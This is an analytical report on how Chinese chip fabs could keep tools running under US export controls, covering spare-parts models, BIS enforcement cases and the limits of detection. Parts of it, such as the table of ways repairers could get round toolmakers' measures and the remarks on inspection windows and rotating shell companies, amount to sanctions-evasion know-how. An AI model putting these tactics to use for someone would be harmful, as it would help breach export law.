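Chinese toolmakers' share of world sales rose in a year by 2.4 percentage points for deposition tools and by 2.8 for ion implanters. These world shares understate how much Chinese equipment is available to Chinese fabs. But they are a poor guide to the supply of spare parts, since a Chinese etcher may contain an American generator and a Japanese pump. McGuire describes China's toolmakers as extremely reliant on American and allied components. If so, a cutoff that covered components as well as tools could leave a fab short of parts for its Chinese machines too.

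### Chinese-made scanners

A fab that cannot repair an etcher can often buy a Chinese one instead, but Chinese immersion scanners are only beginning to become available. In July 2026 a source told Reuters that the state-owned company Aishengna had begun mass-producing them (Potkin, *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools, source says*). The Information, a technology news outlet, put the planned output at about five machines in 2026 and roughly 20 in 2027, with the first going to SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT.

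These numbers do not match the 12 machines that Yuliangsheng expected to make by the end of 2026. Given the links between the two companies, the reports may describe some of the same machines, or one of them may be wrong. Both numbers are small compared with the roughly 130 immersion scanners that ASML expects to ship worldwide in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. In the article *Lithography War*, @lithos_graphein (2026), a lithography engineer who appears to be the same person as Lithos Graphien, estimates that China already has about 350 in operation. Even if Aishengna meets the targets reported by The Information, its 25 machines would equal about 7% of that fleet by the end of 2027.

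Chinese scanners would also do less work than ASML's. Potkin's source said Aishengna's scanner needed more testing and was far from matching ASML's machines. Analysts at JP Morgan Chase cautioned that building a few scanners is very different from building ones that stay accurate and reliable over thousands of wafers. In September, UBS put Chinese lithography at roughly the level ASML had reached in 2004, and Lin expected Chinese machines to take several years to approach ASML's productivity. SMIC has been testing a Yuliangsheng scanner designed for 28-nanometre chips, using repeated exposures to reach 7 nanometres. Each extra exposure takes up time on a machine that is already slow and scarce.

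@lithos_graphein dismisses estimates that China will make scanners equal to the restricted ASML models by 2030, noting that Nikon's immersion scanners are as good as ASML's and still cannot win a place in advanced fabs. That comparison is less useful for predicting what would happen after a cutoff, because Nikon's customers can buy from ASML, while Chinese fabs would have to choose between a poor scanner and none. Senior Chinese executives are not confident either. According to Tom's Hardware, the co-founder of SMIC, with leaders of YMTC and the toolmaker Naura, publicly described China's chip equipment industry as "small, fragmented, and weak".

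### An illustrative model

A simple calculation shows which of these facts matter most. The numbers in it are invented, because nobody has published the real ones. Suppose a fab has *N* identical tools, each of which uses *λ* units of a certain part every year. The fab starts with *S* units in stock and can buy *r* units a year from resellers. The stock then lasts for *T* years:

T = S / (N × λ − r)

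A fab with 300 parts in stock and 100 tools that each use one part a year can run for three years. If it can also buy 40 resold parts a year, the stock shrinks by only 60 a year and lasts five years. If it can buy 100 a year, the stock never runs out. A modest supply of resold parts can therefore keep a fab running much longer, especially if that supply nearly meets demand.

Resale also matters after the stock runs out, because 40 parts a year can keep 40 of the 100 tools running for as long as the supply continues. *T* is therefore the time until the fab first has a tool it cannot repair, and the fab may keep making chips for much longer.

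A real tool has many parts, each with its own stock and rate of use. The next table gives invented figures for four of them at a fab with 100 scanners.

| Part | In stock | Used each year | Resold parts each year | Stock lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valve | 300 | 100 | 100 | Indefinitely |
| Pump | 300 | 100 | 40 | 5 years |
| Laser chamber | 150 | 100 | 25 | 2 years |
| Alignment sensor | 10 | 10 | 0 | 1 year |

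A fab with a one-year supply of sensors and a five-year supply of pumps runs into trouble after one year, because the part that runs out first sets the limit. For the same reason, a government trying to stop the fab would gain nothing by intercepting pumps if the fab already couldn't get sensors.

The shortage of laser chambers begins later than the shortage of sensors but does more damage. Sensors rarely fail, so at first the fab loses only about ten scanners a year, or about a tenth of its capacity, for lack of replacements. But every scanner needs a new laser chamber each year. Once the fab's stock of chambers runs out, resellers can supply enough for only 25 scanners, and most of the others will stop within about a year.

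Fabs can delay this by cannibalising tools, which means taking parts from one machine to keep another running. This works well when machines fail for different reasons. For example, suppose a fab has 100 scanners and no spare parts, and in one year the sensor fails in ten scanners, the laser in ten others and the stage in another ten. Without cannibalising, 30 scanners would be out of action. But the fab would still have 90 working sensors, lasers and stages, so its engineers could assemble 90 working scanners. If the laser had failed in all 30, swapping parts would not help, because taking a laser from a working scanner would stop that scanner.

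A fab can also take spare parts from working tools. Take the original example of 100 tools and 300 parts, with no resale. If the fab shuts down 50 tools and removes one good part from each, it has 350 parts and uses only 50 a year. The stock lasts seven years instead of three, but the fab loses half its output. If the remaining tools run twice as hard to make up the difference, parts that wear with use will wear out twice as fast, and the stock will last only three and a half years. Parts from the donor tools will also be partly worn, which shortens both periods.

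In the model, the most pessimistic forecast, that every scanner would stop within a year, holds only if each one needs something during that year that only the original suppliers could provide and that no fab had in stock. That might be a laser chamber at a fab that runs its scanners very hard, or a software key that expires. Ordinary wear to stages, sensors and lenses probably wouldn't create such a need within a year, given Lithos Graphien's account of how long immersion scanners go between spare parts.

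The effect of a smaller fleet depends on which chips China most wants to make. Fedasiuk and Torres put Huawei's 2026 target at 1.6 million logic dies, the individual chips cut from a wafer, for its AI processors. They calculate that a scanner of the 1980i class could in theory expose 2.4 million wafers a year, counting each exposure of the same wafer separately. Their description of a 7-nanometre chip implies roughly 120 exposures per wafer if every critical layer takes four. If each wafer also yields ten good dies, which is a guess, the target requires 160,000 wafers and 19.2 million exposures. Eight scanners could do that in a year at their theoretical maximum, or 16 at half speed, which is less than 5% of the estimated fleet of 350.

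This is only a rough indication, because phone processors compete for the same production lines, the scanners belong to several companies, and some are not accurate enough for 7-nanometre work. But it suggests that scanners for AI chips could be among the last to stop if the Chinese government were willing to close lines making simpler chips and redistribute their parts. That strategy would fail if the scarce item were something that could not be taken from another machine, such as a software key or a calibration procedure known only to ASML.

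## Which cases have been caught and punished?

American authorities have penalised three companies and won one guilty plea over goods sent to listed Chinese organisations without a licence. None of the four was an independent parts dealer. Applied Materials received the largest penalty, about $252 million, for sending modules for new machines to SMIC through South Korea. The cases against the factory builder Exyte and the machine-tool maker Haas Automation were closer to the everyday trade in parts, and BIS imposed a $1.5 million penalty on each company.

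### Applied Materials and the Korean route

Until September 2020, Applied built the main modules of SMIC's ion implanters in Gloucester, Massachusetts, and shipped them straight to China. The modules included the beamline, which steers the charged atoms, and the end station, which holds the wafer. An outer enclosure and an automated loading unit came from elsewhere in Asia by way of Singapore. Those two pieces were foreign-made and fell outside the American rules on foreign goods, although the implanter could not run safely without them.

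According to BIS's *Order Relating to Applied Materials Inc. and Applied Materials Korea*, Applied began planning another route in spring 2020 because it expected new restrictions on some Chinese customers. Workers in Gloucester would partly build the modules. Applied would ship them, with the remaining parts, to a Korean subsidiary that had mainly refurbished old implanters. The subsidiary would finish and test the modules and send them to SMIC.

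On 25 September 2020 BIS told Applied by letter that it needed a licence to send SMIC certain goods, including anything in 3B991, the broad entry that covered nearly all the modules. The next day a managing director at Applied's implanter subsidiary told employees to "go into hyper drive" on South Korea. SMIC joined the Entity List on 18 December, and the first shipment through South Korea left in March 2021. By June 2022 Applied had delivered modules for 54 implanters, worth $118.5 million, without a licence. BIS also charged it with two attempted shipments, each worth $3.9 million.

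Applied was asking BIS for licences throughout this period, but it feared that SMIC would not wait. It estimated in internal documents that it could lose $112 million to $150 million a year in implanter revenue. Competitors were offering to deliver at once, and SMIC told Applied that a lack of implanters was delaying the expansion of one of its Beijing plants.

The company based its defence on customs law, which treats goods as products of the country where they were last "substantially transformed", that is, turned into something with a new name, character or use. Applied's trade-compliance staff reasoned that the work in Korea met this test, relying heavily on the hours worked there. If the modules were Korean, they would fall outside the EAR unless they contained too much controlled American content or came under the foreign direct product rule. Applied's computer system automatically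 blocked shipments to SMIC, and employees overrode the block whenever a shipment passed a checklist based on this reasoning.

BIS replied that the EAR contain no such test. Applied had begun production in Massachusetts after SMIC placed an order, and had sent virtually all the remaining parts from there, including the foreign-made ones, solely to fill that order. Assembling and testing them in Korea did not create a Korean product. The content threshold applies only to foreign-made goods, so Applied should not have done that calculation, and labour doesn't count towards it anyway. In some cases no work was done in Korea. One module of the high-current implanters was only stored there before going on to China.

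BIS did not say how much foreign content would have made the modules Korean. It said only that goods begun in the United States remain American if the work abroad adds "little or no" foreign content shipped from outside the United States. In *BIS Imposes Record Penalty on Applied Materials*, the law firm ArentFox Schiff criticises this omission and asks whether the result would have changed if Applied had bought the foreign parts elsewhere, or had sent American parts to Korea for general stock instead of a particular order.

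The ruling changes little for a single American-made spare, because such a part stays American wherever it goes. It matters more for units completed or rebuilt abroad. If a workshop in Singapore receives a half-built American gas-delivery unit and American valves, then assembles and tests the unit for SMIC, the unit is still American under BIS's reasoning and needs a licence, even if it is EAR99. BIS would presumably say the same of a used American module that a Korean shop had cleaned and tested, since cleaning and testing add even less than assembly does.

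A unit that the workshop builds mainly from Japanese and Malaysian parts, with a few American circuit boards, could count as foreign. The seller would then have to apply the content threshold and the foreign direct product rule. The unit's origin can decide whether a sale is lawful, since a genuinely Korean 3B991 module might not need an American licence to go to a footnote 5 fab. Applied itself could not rely on foreign origin at an advanced fab, because the limits on American companies also cover foreign goods.

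### The penalty, and the machines left behind

The penalty was exactly twice the value of the goods. BIS (2026) described this as the legal maximum and its second-highest penalty ever. The highest, according to Supply Chain Dive, was the $300 million that Seagate paid in 2023 for shipping hard drives to Huawei. Applied must also audit its compliance for 2026 and 2027. BIS imposed a three-year export ban but suspended it, and can activate the ban if Applied fails to pay or to complete the audits. ArentFox Schiff points out that a new violation alone would not trigger the ban.

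Applied admitted the conduct, and BIS accepted that the company had misunderstood the rules. BIS can impose a civil penalty without proving that a company meant to break the law, whereas a criminal conviction requires wilful conduct. Applied Materials (2026) said that the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission had closed their investigations without action. The internal emails show that Applied was in a great hurry to keep a customer. But it was also applying for licences to ship the same kind of equipment to the same customer, which suggests that it was not trying to hide the business.

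BIS did not explain in its order how it learned of the shipments. According to The Sunday Guardian, the case became public in 2023, when Reuters reported a criminal investigation. BIS announced the penalty more than three and a half years after the last delivery, and by then the employees and executives responsible had left the company.

The order does not require Applied to recover the 54 implanters. But repairers now have public notice that some of SMIC's implanters of these models arrived without the required licence, so those who work on one for SMIC risk breaching General Prohibition 10.

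The order also gives some indication of how long SMIC can keep American machines running. SMIC bought 180 tools from Applied between 2016 and 2020 for about $1.4 billion, and BIS wrote in 2026 that many were still operating. The tools may have had some lawful American support, but BIS's statement is still better evidence than most that listing a fab does not quickly disable its equipment.

### Ordinary goods bought inside China

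In the Applied case, the toolmaker itself sold specialised modules for new machines. A smaller case shows how BIS treats everyday components from local distributors. Exyte, based in Stuttgart, designs and builds factories. BIS's *Order Relating to Exyte Management GmbH*, which followed a settlement signed in December 2025, concerns purchases that Exyte's Shanghai subsidiary arranged for SMIC Beijing to build a fab.

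The subsidiary had suppliers in China transfer goods to SMIC Beijing without a licence 13 times between March 2021 and March 2022. The 884 items, worth $2.85 million, were 450 flowmeters, 352 pressure transmitters, 75 flowmeters for exhaust stacks, six devices that protect equipment from dips in voltage, and one programmable controller. All were EAR99, so they needed a licence only because the customer was on the Entity List.

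BIS charged Exyte with causing or aiding unlicensed transfers within China, not with exporting. The subsidiary knew that SMIC Beijing was the customer but did not realise that American law could apply when a distributor in China sold to a buyer in China, and Exyte's compliance programme did not properly cover such sales. The legal position is the same when one Chinese fab resells an American-made seal kit to another. On this theory, a broker who arranges such a resale could be liable without owning the part.

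BIS knew about the transfers because Exyte reported them after investigating and hiring outside lawyers. Exyte's $1.5 million penalty was a little over half the value of the goods, and the order imposed nothing on the distributors. Exyte, a German engineering group with clients around the world, had stronger reasons to confess and settle than a small distributor that sells only inside China.

### Spare parts for machines already sold

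Haas Automation, a Californian company, makes computer-controlled metal-cutting machines, not chipmaking tools. But its case is the closest of the four to the spare parts trade, because almost all the charges concerned repairs to machines customers already owned.

According to BIS's *Order Relating to Haas Automation, Inc*, issued in January 2025, and the accompanying charging letter, customers request parts from the authorised distributor for their region, which orders them from Haas through a website. Haas checked customers against the Entity List when it first sold them a machine, and again if it learned that their name or address had changed. It did not always check when a distributor ordered a replacement part years later, by which time most of the customers in the case had been added to the list.

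Haas's distributors supplied parts to six listed organisations in China 32 times between 2019 and 2024, and to two in Russia nine times. The parts were EAR99 items such as gearboxes, battery kits and adapters for position sensors, worth $29,254 altogether, or about $700 per sale. At least two of the sales to China took place after Haas knew BIS was looking into its compliance. One customer, Beihang University, had been on the list since 2001, and Haas had shipped it the machine itself in 2011 without authorisation.

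Haas also supplied the 14th Research Institute of CETC. Another CETC institute bought the ASML part in the Nieuwsuur report. Dutch rules allowed ASML's sale if the part was unlisted, but Haas broke American law by supplying unlisted parts to the 14th institute without a licence.

BIS fined Haas about 51 times what the parts were worth. The law caps the fine for each violation at twice the value of the transaction or a fixed sum, whichever is greater. For Applied, the maximum was twice the value. The fixed sum was originally $300,000 and rises with inflation, so a supplier of cheap parts can be fined far more than it earned from them. Haas faced 42 charges, one of them for inaccurate export filings. Its penalty was less than an eighth of the maximum, and Exyte's was at most about a quarter. Haas had to hire an outside consultant for its two compliance audits, while Applied may audit itself.

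The Treasury Department's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which enforces sanctions, reached a separate settlement with Haas on the same day. Haas agreed to pay $1,044,781 for supplying sanctioned Russian companies with one machine, 13 orders of spare parts and seven unlock codes (OFAC, 2025). Haas issues these codes to customers who have paid in full, and a machine without its code shuts down if a payment falls overdue. BIS put the two agencies' combined penalties at about $2.5 million.

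OFAC treated the codes as much more serious than the parts. Before reductions, the penalty was $2.95 million for the machine and the codes together, and $40,000 for all 13 parts orders. OFAC was applying sanctions law, so BIS does not have to weigh parts and codes the same way. But the distinction also makes sense for chipmaking tools, because a fab that cannot get a gearbox from the toolmaker may find one at a dealer, but may have no other source for a software key.

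Some of the Chinese distributors that handled Haas's parts were independently owned, but they were authorised suppliers and ordered through Haas's website, so Haas had a record of the sales. When a dealer buys a dismantled machine and sells its parts, the manufacturer has no such record.

### A hidden buyer

Exyte knew who its customer was, and Haas could have checked its customers' names. In the fourth case, the buyers tried to conceal the customer, much as intermediaries reportedly do in the parts trade. The Justice Department's *Chinese National Arrested in United States for Alleged Scheme to Illegally Export* describes the indictment of two Chinese nationals, Han Li and Lin Chen, over a machine that cuts finished wafers into chips. Dynatex International of Santa Rosa, California, made the machine, and the intended user was Chengdu GaStone Technology, which had been on the Entity List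 since August 2014.

According to the indictment, Li and Chen presented another company, Jiangsu Hantang International, as the buyer and final user. They also told Dynatex to make sure the export paperwork did not name GaStone as the recipient. A supplier that checked only the name on the order would have found a Nanjing trading company instead of the listed customer.

A grand jury indicted the pair in December 2020, but the indictment stayed sealed until officers arrested Chen in Chicago. The department believed at the time that Li was in China. Chen pleaded guilty in October 2024 to causing an unlawful export, one of four charges, according to *Chinese National Pleads Guilty To Illegally Exporting Semiconductor Manufacturing Machine*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California. Chen admitted knowing by early December 2015 that GaStone could not receive the machine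 without a licence, and arranging the sale about a week later.

The judge set sentencing for 28 January 2025. The offence carries a maximum penalty of 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine. Both announcements came before sentencing, so neither gives the sentence. The case concerned a single machine, and the plea came nearly nine years after the sale. The case shows that a front company can obtain controlled chipmaking equipment from an American manufacturer. It is weaker evidence about spares, since a buyer of a second-hand circuit board may never need to approach the manufacturer.

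### The unproven allegation about ASML

The American commerce secretary warned in June 2026 that China might have an EUV scanner. This is the most serious recent suspicion, but it has not led to any known charge. Shah, Dey and Peverieri quote ASML's denial in *ASML denies selling EUV chipmaking tool to China*. The denial covers EUV scanners and parts specially designed for them, but not general-purpose parts that also fit them.

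The Dutch foreign ministry responded that everything explicitly covered by its rules needs a licence, including components, and that it intervenes where necessary. Three weeks later the trade minister told a member of parliament that the authorities act when there is reason for enforcement, and that there was currently no such reason (Sjoerdsma, 2026, *Beantwoording vragen van het lid Hoogeveen (JA21)*). He would not say whether Washington had shared any evidence, or whether the cabinet had known of the accusation before the press reported it. He agreed that unproven allegations and foreign pressure should not steer Dutch export controls.

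His answer shows that the Dutch authorities were taking no enforcement action on 10 July, but not that they had investigated the claim and found it false. The American side has published no evidence either, so the allegation remains unresolved.

### The cases compared

American authorities brought all four cases that ended in punishment. Authorities elsewhere can prosecute only breaches of their own laws, and many sales that break American rules do not break local laws.

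| Case | Goods | Route | How it came to light | Violation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applied Materials | Modules for 56 ion implanters, worth $126 million, including two attempted shipments | Massachusetts to South Korea to SMIC | BIS's order does not say; press reported an investigation in 2023 | Re-exporting American goods to a restricted buyer without a licence, and attempting to | $252.5 million penalty, 2026 |
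| Exyte | 884 EAR99 items for a fab, worth $2.85 million | Distributors in China to SMIC Beijing | Exyte disclosed it | Causing or aiding unlicensed transfers inside China | $1.5 million penalty, settled in 2025 |
| Haas Automation | EAR99 spare parts for metal-cutting machines, worth $29,254 | Authorised distributors to listed users in China and Russia | A BIS inquiry, under way by October 2023 | Aiding unlicensed sales; inaccurate export filings | $1.5 million to BIS and $1.04 million to OFAC, 2025 |
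| Li and Chen | One wafer-cutting machine | California to Chengdu GaStone, in the name of a trading company | Announcements do not say | Chen admitted causing an unlawful export | Chen pleaded guilty, 2024; Li believed to be in China when the case was unsealed |

Authorities did not punish an independent reseller of chipmaking parts in any of these cases. Exyte's purchases came closest, because they went through local distributors, but BIS penalised the engineering company that arranged them. Jiangsu Hantang was a front for buying a complete machine, not a parts dealer. Four cases are too few to show that no reseller has ever faced charges in the United States, and the table does not cover prosecutions in South Korea, Japan, Taiwan or the Netherlands.

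## How do governments and toolmakers detect resale, and where does detection fail?

Governments and toolmakers have a fair chance of tracing a large module that its maker sold to a named fab, because it has a serial number, export papers and often a service record. They have little chance of tracing a used pump or a seal that is resold inside China. BIS has only 25 enforcement officials outside the United States, and they need Beijing's approval to visit a Chinese fab. Penalties for illegal resale are high, but American authorities can rarely impose them on a seller who stays in China.

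### Screening the buyer

Before shipping anything, the seller first checks the customer's name against American lists of restricted organisations, which the US government combines in one searchable database. This will stop a direct order from SMIC for any part, but not an order from an unlisted trading company in Singapore that plans to resell the part to SMIC.

Sellers largely decide how thorough their compliance programmes are. BIS does not require chip companies to include anything specific in them, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *The U.S. Technology Fueling Russia's War in Ukraine* (2024). Coastal PVA Technology, a Californian company that makes brushes used in chip factories, had no formal programme. It sold EAR99 brushes to two SMIC subsidiaries, partly through distributors, and settled with BIS in April 2026 for more than $1.5 million, according to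 Kharon (2026), a sanctions research firm. An executive said Coastal had not known that the sales needed a licence. The case shows that BIS can find sales of generic consumables when the manufacturer is American and its distributors' customers are on record.

According to the Commerce Department's *China Country Commercial Guide*, an exporter applying for a licence to ship listed goods worth more than $50,000 may also have to obtain an end-user statement, identifying who will use the goods, from China's commerce ministry through the importer. The requirement sometimes applies to cheaper goods too. But because it is part of licensing, a seal kit that needs no licence also needs no statement.

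Many exporters ask Chinese distributors to name their customers even when no rule requires it. Fisher-Owens, a sanctions lawyer, told Kharon that some distributors may now refuse because Beijing has instructed Chinese companies to ignore American sanctions on certain oil refineries. Others will probably still cooperate to keep their foreign suppliers happy.

### Warning signs and letters

Under BIS's *"Know Your Customer" Guidance and Red Flags*, a seller does not generally have to check what a customer says unless there is a warning sign, or red flag. If there is one, the seller must investigate, and either resolve the doubt, drop the sale or take the matter to BIS. A company may not avoid red flags by telling its sales staff to keep customers from discussing where the goods are going. What one employee knows can count as the company's knowledge.

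Several of the 29 red flags on the list could apply to spare parts. A customer may decline routine installation, offer cash for something very expensive, or give a freight company as the final destination. Declining installation is suspicious only for parts that the toolmaker would normally install, such as a scanner's laser but not a rubber seal.

One red flag is an order for enough parts to service 100 machines when the seller knows that the country has only two. BIS wrote this example for military and space equipment, but a toolmaker could make the same comparison because it knows roughly how many of its machines each fab owns. A pump manufacturer could not, because its pumps also fit machines in laboratories and food factories.

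BIS can also send a company an "is informed" letter, which tells it that it needs a licence for certain goods or customers. Applied Materials received one about SMIC in 2020, according to an earlier Kharon article. BIS can issue these letters quickly, and the recipient cannot later claim ignorance. But a letter binds only the company that receives it. A dealer with the same part could keep selling it until BIS publicly restricted the buyer, and BIS cannot write to a dealer it doesn't know about.

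### Customs data

Exporters leave a record when they declare goods to customs. For any item on the American control list going to China, they must file the ECCN and other details, whatever the item is worth. For unlisted goods that need no licence, they generally have to file only if goods of one type in the shipment are worth more than $2,500. The spare parts in the Haas case averaged about $700 a sale. A small parcel of seals can therefore leave the United States without an export filing.

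BIS analysts look for suspicious shipments by combining shipping records, licences and intelligence reports, according to Commerce Department OIG (2026), the department's internal auditor. Outsiders can do something similar with commercial trade records, which Nieuwsuur's journalists used to identify five of ASML's Chinese customers. That worked because the records named ASML as the seller. If a Malaysian dealer had bought the same parts and shipped them on, the records would have shown an ASML sale to Malaysia and a separate sale by an obscure company to China.

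Tariff codes are too broad to identify most parts. The international tariff system has a category for parts of chipmaking machines, but it does not distinguish a stage for a restricted scanner from one for an older model, or a new part from a used one. Vacuum pumps and rubber seals usually fall under general categories that cover many industries. A dealer can also falsely declare a scanner's circuit board as ordinary industrial electronics, a category where analysts are unlikely to look.

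Analysts can still look for unusual increases in trade. Some countries imported substantially more American chips in 2022 and 2023, after Russia invaded Ukraine, and the Senate subcommittee identified them as possible routes to Russia. The method is less useful for chipmaking parts, because Malaysia and Singapore have their own chip factories and therefore good reasons to import more pumps. BIS also lacks the tools to search all the data it could use. Its core computer systems date from 2006, according to the subcommittee.

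When one Chinese fab sells a part to another, there is no customs declaration to search.

### Visits to the buyer

An end-use check is a visit by American officials to a foreign company involved in a sale. They check whether the company is genuine and, if the goods have arrived, whether it is using them as promised. BIS can do this before or after shipment, even for goods that needed no licence.

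How much an official can learn from a visit depends heavily on the part. The official can compare the serial number on a wafer stage with the one in the export papers. A seal may already have worn out and been thrown away. If a generic pump is on a shelf, the official can confirm only that the fab has not used it yet.

BIS has gained staff and money recently. Kessler, who heads BIS, gave Congress the latest figures in July in *FY27 BIS Budget* (2026), while asking for more than twice as much money for enforcement. The older figures below come from BIS's *Fiscal Year 2026 President's Budget Request* (2025) and from *Export Controls* (2025), a report by GAO, Congress's auditor.

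| Measure, all countries and industries | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcement budget | $86 million, 2024 | $122 million, 2026 |
| Enforcement positions | 247, 2024 | 299, 2026 |
| Enforcement officials overseas | 12, mid-2025 | 25, July 2026 |
| End-use checks in a year | 1,509, 2023 | More than 1,440, 2024 |

BIS's enforcement staff cover every product under its control, from firearms to AI chips. In mid-2025 BIS had about 150 criminal investigators, with an average of 23 cases each. FBI and Homeland Security agents doing similar work had 6 to 10 each. Only 33 technical staff were available to tell the investigators whether an item needed a licence. This shortage is a particular problem for spare parts, because deciding whether a circuit board is "specially designed" may require its design history.

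The overseas officials are also thinly spread. When BIS had officers in only nine foreign locations, the Heritage Foundation's *The $122 Million That Can Protect America's Technological Edge* noted that one officer covered all of South-East Asia and Australia. The region includes Singapore and Malaysia, where many dealers in chipmaking parts could operate. BIS has since doubled its overseas staff, but Kessler did not say where the new officials are.

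### Beijing's conditions

American officials need the Chinese government's approval for each check at a Chinese fab, and the check must take place within 180 days of shipment. The two governments agreed on these procedures in 2004, and a House committee criticised the terms in a 2023 report, according to a summary by the law firm Kelley Drye. In other countries, American officials have much more freedom and can visit up to five years after shipment.

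The 180-day limit helps resellers of spare parts, because a fab can keep a circuit board in its storeroom for six months, show it to an inspector if one comes, and then sell it. The need for approval also gives the fab time to prepare. In a recent American case over AI servers, prosecutors allege that smugglers set out dummy machines with false serial numbers before inspections, according to FDD's *Exposure of Major Chinese-Linked Chip Smuggling Operations Shows Limits of Industry Self-Policing* (2026). Relabelling a circuit board would be easier than faking a server.

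For more than two years before October 2022, China allowed no end-use checks. BIS then changed its policy so that if a government prevents a check, BIS can put the company on its Unverified List, which makes American goods harder to buy. If the check has still not happened after 60 days, BIS can move the company to the Entity List. When it announced the policy, BIS put 31 Chinese organisations, including YMTC, on the Unverified List, according to JD Supra's *BIS Announces New End-Use Check Policy*. Within weeks, affected companies were contacting American officials to arrange visits, as Pan reported in the South China Morning Post.

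The threat worked, and BIS completed more than 130 checks in China in the following year, an official said in January 2024 (Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Has Completed Over 130 China End-Use Checks Since UVL Policy Change* (2024)). That was around 9% of BIS's checks worldwide. More recent public counts for China are hard to find, though a 2025 law requires the Commerce Department to report on its checks to Congress every year (Mondaq's *Department of Commerce Required to Annually Report Export Licensing Information to Congress*).

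The policy has less effect on companies that are already on the Entity List, such as SMIC, because BIS has already carried out its main threat against them. It works best on unlisted fabs that still want American parts.

### Informants and confessions

People inside fabs and dealerships are probably the best source of information on the resale of small parts, because nobody else sees the parts move. American law allows BIS to pay informants, and insiders supplied much of what the Financial Times and Reuters reported about the trade. None of the official accounts of cases that ended in penalties credits an informant, although BIS would have good reason to conceal one. A Chinese employee who reported a sale to the American government would face serious legal risks at home.

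Companies also report their own violations, as Exyte did, and can expect a smaller penalty if they do so. A small dealer inside China has much less reason to come forward, because BIS would struggle to punish it.

### What toolmakers can do

Toolmakers usually know more than governments about where their parts are. The table lists the main measures toolmakers can take. "Undocumented" means none of the cases or news investigations described so far mentions the measure being used in chipmaking, though toolmakers may use it without saying so.

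| Measure | Evidence of use | How an independent repairer could get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Serial numbers and repair histories | ASML's repair engineers trace the history of failed parts | Change the label, or never send the part to the toolmaker |
| Electronic part authentication | Undocumented | Reuse the identity chip from a genuine part, or alter the tool's software |
| Return of worn modules in exchange for new ones | ASML takes back and reuses parts; no evidence that it makes this a condition of sale | Hand in a worn module from a dismantled tool |
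| Contract clauses against resale | Undocumented | Buy from a later owner who never signed the contract |
| Software locks | Software keys exist for chipmaking tools; Haas uses time-limited codes on metal-cutting machines | Keep the old software running, or write a replacement |
| Remote diagnostics | ASML monitors its tools, according to Lithos Graphien | Disconnect the tool |
| Limits on order quantities | Undocumented | Order through a fab with more tools |

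Part authentication would work much as it does in an office printer. Each part contains a small chip with a unique code, and the machine will not run if the code is missing or has already been used in another machine. This could stop crude copies, but a genuine second-hand part would have a valid code, so the toolmaker would also have to link each code to one machine.

Printers also show how such measures fail. Lexmark, the American printer company, sold toner cartridges at a discount on condition that customers did not reuse or resell them, and fitted a chip to enforce this. Other companies bought the empty cartridges, bypassed the chip and refilled them. The US Supreme Court ruled in 2017 that Lexmark could not use its patents to stop them, because its patent rights in each cartridge ended when the cartridge was sold. Lexmark could still enforce its contracts, but only against the customers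 who had signed them. A toolmaker that relied on American patent law to prevent resale would face the same obstacle, though breaking a software lock may breach copyright law. Export licence requirements would still apply.

Chinese fabs have reportedly fitted second-hand stages and sensors to ASML's scanners and kept the scanners running. If the scanners do authenticate these parts, either the second-hand ones passed the check or engineers found a way around it.

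Limiting orders is simpler but inexact. Suppose a fab has 20 scanners, each of which uses about one laser chamber a year, and orders 25 chambers. The extra five might be for resale, but they might also be a sensible reserve, or the fab might be running its scanners unusually hard. Refusing every order above 20 would sometimes leave an honest customer with idle machines, while allowing 25 could supply another fab with five chambers a year. The toolmaker could ask for each worn chamber back before sending a new one, and check that its serial number matched a scanner at that fab. This would make resale much harder as long as the fab still wanted the toolmaker's parts, but it would be impractical for parts not valuable enough to track, such as seals.

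Remote diagnostics can show that someone has changed a module or that a tool is running more than its owner admits, but only while the toolmaker is still connected to the fab. When American companies ended remote support at advanced Chinese fabs, as McGuire described, they lost this information about the fabs where diversion matters most to the American government.

Most of these measures would also hinder lawful repairers. A toolmaker has a commercial interest in that, since resold parts displace its own sales. A fab making chips for washing machines may be unable to keep an old etcher running without these repairers.

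### Does the risk of a fine deter resellers?

A rough calculation shows how likely punishment has to be before illegal resale stops paying. Suppose a dealer sells a part for a price *V*, makes a profit of half that price, and pays a fine of twice the price if caught. If *p* is the chance of being fined, the sale pays on average as long as:

0.5 × V > p × 2 × V

The price cancels out, leaving *p* < 0.25. The dealer comes out ahead unless the chance of a fine is above 25%.

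The law is much harsher than this for cheap parts, because the maximum fine never falls below a fixed sum. That sum is now about $374,000, according to *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement* (2026) by Peters, who runs enforcement at BIS. It is the maximum fine for any sale below about $187,000, which includes most sales of spare parts.

| Sale price | Profit at 50% | Maximum fine | Chance of a fine at which resale stops paying |
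|---|---|---|---|
| $700 | $350 | $374,000 | 0.1% |
| $20,000 | $10,000 | $374,000 | 2.7% |
| $187,000 | $93,500 | $374,000 | 25% |
| $1 million | $500,000 | $2 million | 25% |

The maximum penalty should therefore deter a dealer from selling a gearbox far more than from selling a lens, but BIS seldom imposes it. Haas paid BIS about $37,000 for each sale of parts. At that rate, the chance of a fine needed to deter the sale of a $700 part rises from 0.1% to about 1%. Exyte paid roughly half the value of the goods, so a dealer who expected the same treatment and made a 50% profit would gain from resale unless the chance of a fine was at least about 95%.

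The risk of being caught also grows with each sale. Suppose each sale has a 1% chance of leading BIS to the dealer, and BIS then discovers all the dealer's other sales. After 40 sales, the chance of being caught is about 33%. For expensive parts, a maximum fine on every sale would make the whole business unprofitable, even though each sale seemed safe on its own. Haas and Applied Materials were both penalised for dozens of transactions at once. A dealer could reduce this risk by using a new company for every few sales.

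Peters told Congress that current fines are too low to deter violations, noting that the law on arms exports allows about $1.2 million per violation. Kessler was more optimistic, reporting that BIS's total penalties rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. But much of the money in recent cases comes from a few large companies, including $95 million from Cadence, which makes chip-design software. The chance that a parts dealer will be fined is unknown because nobody knows how many illegal sales there are. It seems low, since no independent reseller was punished in the cases described above.

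### Prison and export bans

Criminal liability can deter a dealer who would treat a fine as a business expense, because a wilful violation can lead to 20 years in prison. Suppose a dealer would pay $5 million to avoid a conviction, and one in five of those caught is convicted. That adds an average of $1 million to the cost of being caught. Resale of a $200,000 part would then stop being profitable at about a 7% chance of being caught, down from 25%.

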